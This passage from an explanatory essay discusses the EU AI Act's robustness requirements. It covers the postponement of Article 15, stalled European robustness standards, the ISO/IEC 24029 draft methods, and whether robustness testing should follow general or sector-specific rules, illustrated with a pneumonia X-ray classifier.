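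A 2026 amendment further separates robustness from cybersecurity. Some connected products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. If they meet its conditions, they now count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but their makers still have to show robustness separately.

### The postponement and the missing standard

No maker has to comply with Article 15 yet. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

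If a maker first sells a classifier before August 2028, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the maker can keep selling copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption for older products is poorly suited to domain shift, because a classifier can become unreliable without any change in its design when hospitals buy new scanners.

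One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a maker who follows them is legally presumed to comply. In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. According to the Council of the EU, the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work.

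European standards work on robustness has fallen behind work on several other subjects. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency still expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to be the basis for assessing both (AESIA, 2025). By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, listed a transparency standard under that number and no European robustness standard among the major projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, shows that work on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026, but it lists no draft.

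| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of ways to assess neural networks | Published in 2021, later adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft of May 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026, no draft listed |

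The European cybersecurity standard, which covers adversarial examples, is much further along than the one on robustness. The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment three months before the robustness project began.

### What the international standards contain

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the two main international standards organisations, covers only neural networks. Part 1, as Tamponi and colleagues describe it, groups methods for assessing robustness into three families. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls from a reference level. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs, usually under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgment. Part 2 explains how to select and apply formal methods. Like the certificates for image classifiers, these methods prove only that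 a stated property holds over a stated range.

ISO/IEC's (2025) draft of Part 3 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition, and the draft immediately adds that the goal covers "multiple related properties". It separates robustness inside the system's intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The draft also counts resistance to adversarial examples as robustness within the domain, whereas the AI Act treats it as cybersecurity.

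Under the draft standard, the maker describes the intended domain, lists the changes the system is likely to encounter, and sets and justifies a threshold for each before testing. The maker then tests the changes separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeats the tests on fresh data once the system is in use. This resembles filling in Freiesleben and Grote's four blanks, except that the maker must also write down the answers. The draft sets no general threshold, because thresholds should depend on the task, the domain and the use case.

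Under the simplest statistical method, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a set threshold. Like other scores based only on lost accuracy, this can favour a poor classifier over a much better one, so a standard also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

A tester can also estimate the probability of failure by random sampling and compare it with a limit. To be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This method works for random noise but not for attacks.

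The draft also includes a method that, like CLEVER, estimates the steepest local slope with extreme value theory. The draft permits such scores only for comparing models, "not in isolation as an absolute assessment". Goodfellow's objection supports that caution, but it also applies to comparisons, because gradient masking can cause a fragile network to rank first.

The advice on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are, is weaker. The draft suggests that low entropy across all predictions indicates greater robustness. But entropy, like the GREAT Score, depends on the scale of the model's raw scores, which its maker can change without changing any of its answers.

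Tamponi and colleagues had doubted that Part 3 would be detailed enough, and the draft does lack detail on attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness lists some standard attacks but doesn't specify how strong they should be.

### General requirements or tests for each sector

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, favours a small number of "horizontal" requirements, which apply to all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Centre would add sector-specific rules only when strictly necessary. It still wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide a maker's choice of tests.

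There is a strong practical case for requiring robustness in general. The Joint Research Centre points out that a new standard can take a long time because many groups have to agree on it, including small companies and civil society. More than three years after the Commission's request, Europe still has no draft of a general robustness standard, so separate ones for X-rays, exam marking and recruitment could take far longer. General requirements also cover new products that no committee has considered, and they leave a company that sells to several sectors with fewer documents to follow.

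Tamponi and colleagues reply that requirements can hardly be both general and specific enough to guide the choice of tests. If a standard requires only that a system withstand relevant changes, each maker decides which changes are relevant, and compliance can become superficial. They also cite the Commission's own request that standards include specifications for particular domains where relevant, and at least offer a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

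Under their proposal, general standards would set the principles and vocabulary. Standards for each domain would list the likely changes, their causes and suitable remedies, organised by use case, data and model. The European standards organisations would also run a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which makers could add new methods and their own experience.

The repository would help with outdated tests, but it would need money and independent editors. Tamponi and colleagues say that an existing catalogue of tools from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, isn't up to date. Makers also have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass. Because their contributions would not be binding, a maker could ignore a newly discovered weakness until someone revised the official standard.

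Comparability is a weaker argument for general rules than it looks, because requiring developers to choose and justify their own tests makes only the paperwork comparable. To make the results comparable, a standard would have to name the tests, and these have to fit the application, as when X-ray classifiers are tested on X-rays.

Specific tests can be badly chosen too. AESIA's nonbinding guide says that measures of robustness depend on the domain and purpose, and gives the example of a system that detects false reports. The tester replaces 5 percent of the words in each report with random Spanish words and checks whether the system's answer changes. People seldom write this way, and if the test replaces the word for the stolen object, a different answer may be correct. The guide also advises repeating testing and improvement until the system reaches its goal. Unless the maker uses fresh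 data each time, a system can eventually pass by chance.

The 2026 amendment makes the law somewhat more sector-specific. It lets the Commission limit the application of parts of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal protection, and requires it to specify those cases by August 2027. Requirements for AI in machinery will move into the machinery law. The Commission must also request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. These changes give specialists in each sector an opportunity to write better robustness tests, but don't guarantee that they will.

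### What the maker of the X-ray classifier could claim

Suppose a maker trains the pneumonia classifier on data from two hospital systems, as Zech and colleagues did. The table compares what the maker might do under a general rule like the ISO/IEC draft and under an imagined standard for chest X-rays.

| | General rule | Chest X-ray standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the changes | The maker | A committee that includes radiologists |
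| Test | Noise added to new images from the two training systems | New patients at five other hospitals, with 400 cases of pneumonia at each |
| Requirement | The AUC falls by no more than 0.02 | At least 85 percent of pneumonias caught and at most 15 percent false alarms at every hospital |
| Resulting claim | Robust to sensor noise within the intended domain | Meets the stated error limits at five new hospitals |

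The claim in the middle column could be true of a classifier that does much worse at a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues' classifier did in Indiana. An assessor could object that the maker plans to sell to other hospitals and should have included them in the domain. That objection is harder to defend if the instructions limit use to hospitals with "similar patients and equipment", which nearly every buyer could believe describes their own hospital.

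A buyer learns much more from the claim in the last column, but the committee would have to allow for chance. Suppose a classifier really catches 87 percent of pneumonias everywhere. With 400 pneumonia cases per hospital, it has about a 12 percent chance of scoring below 85 percent at any given hospital, and a 46 percent chance of doing so at one or more of the five and so failing despite being good enough. With 2,000 cases per hospital, the chance of failing falls to about 2 percent, but if one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, the maker then needs 100,000 X-rays in all.

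Few small companies could collect that many. Tamponi and colleagues suggest that regulatory sandboxes, test environments supervised by national authorities, could supply data and equipment. They want separate sandboxes for different sectors. A sandbox for medical imaging could keep one large collection of X-rays to test every maker's system on, provided it kept the images secret so that nobody could train on them.
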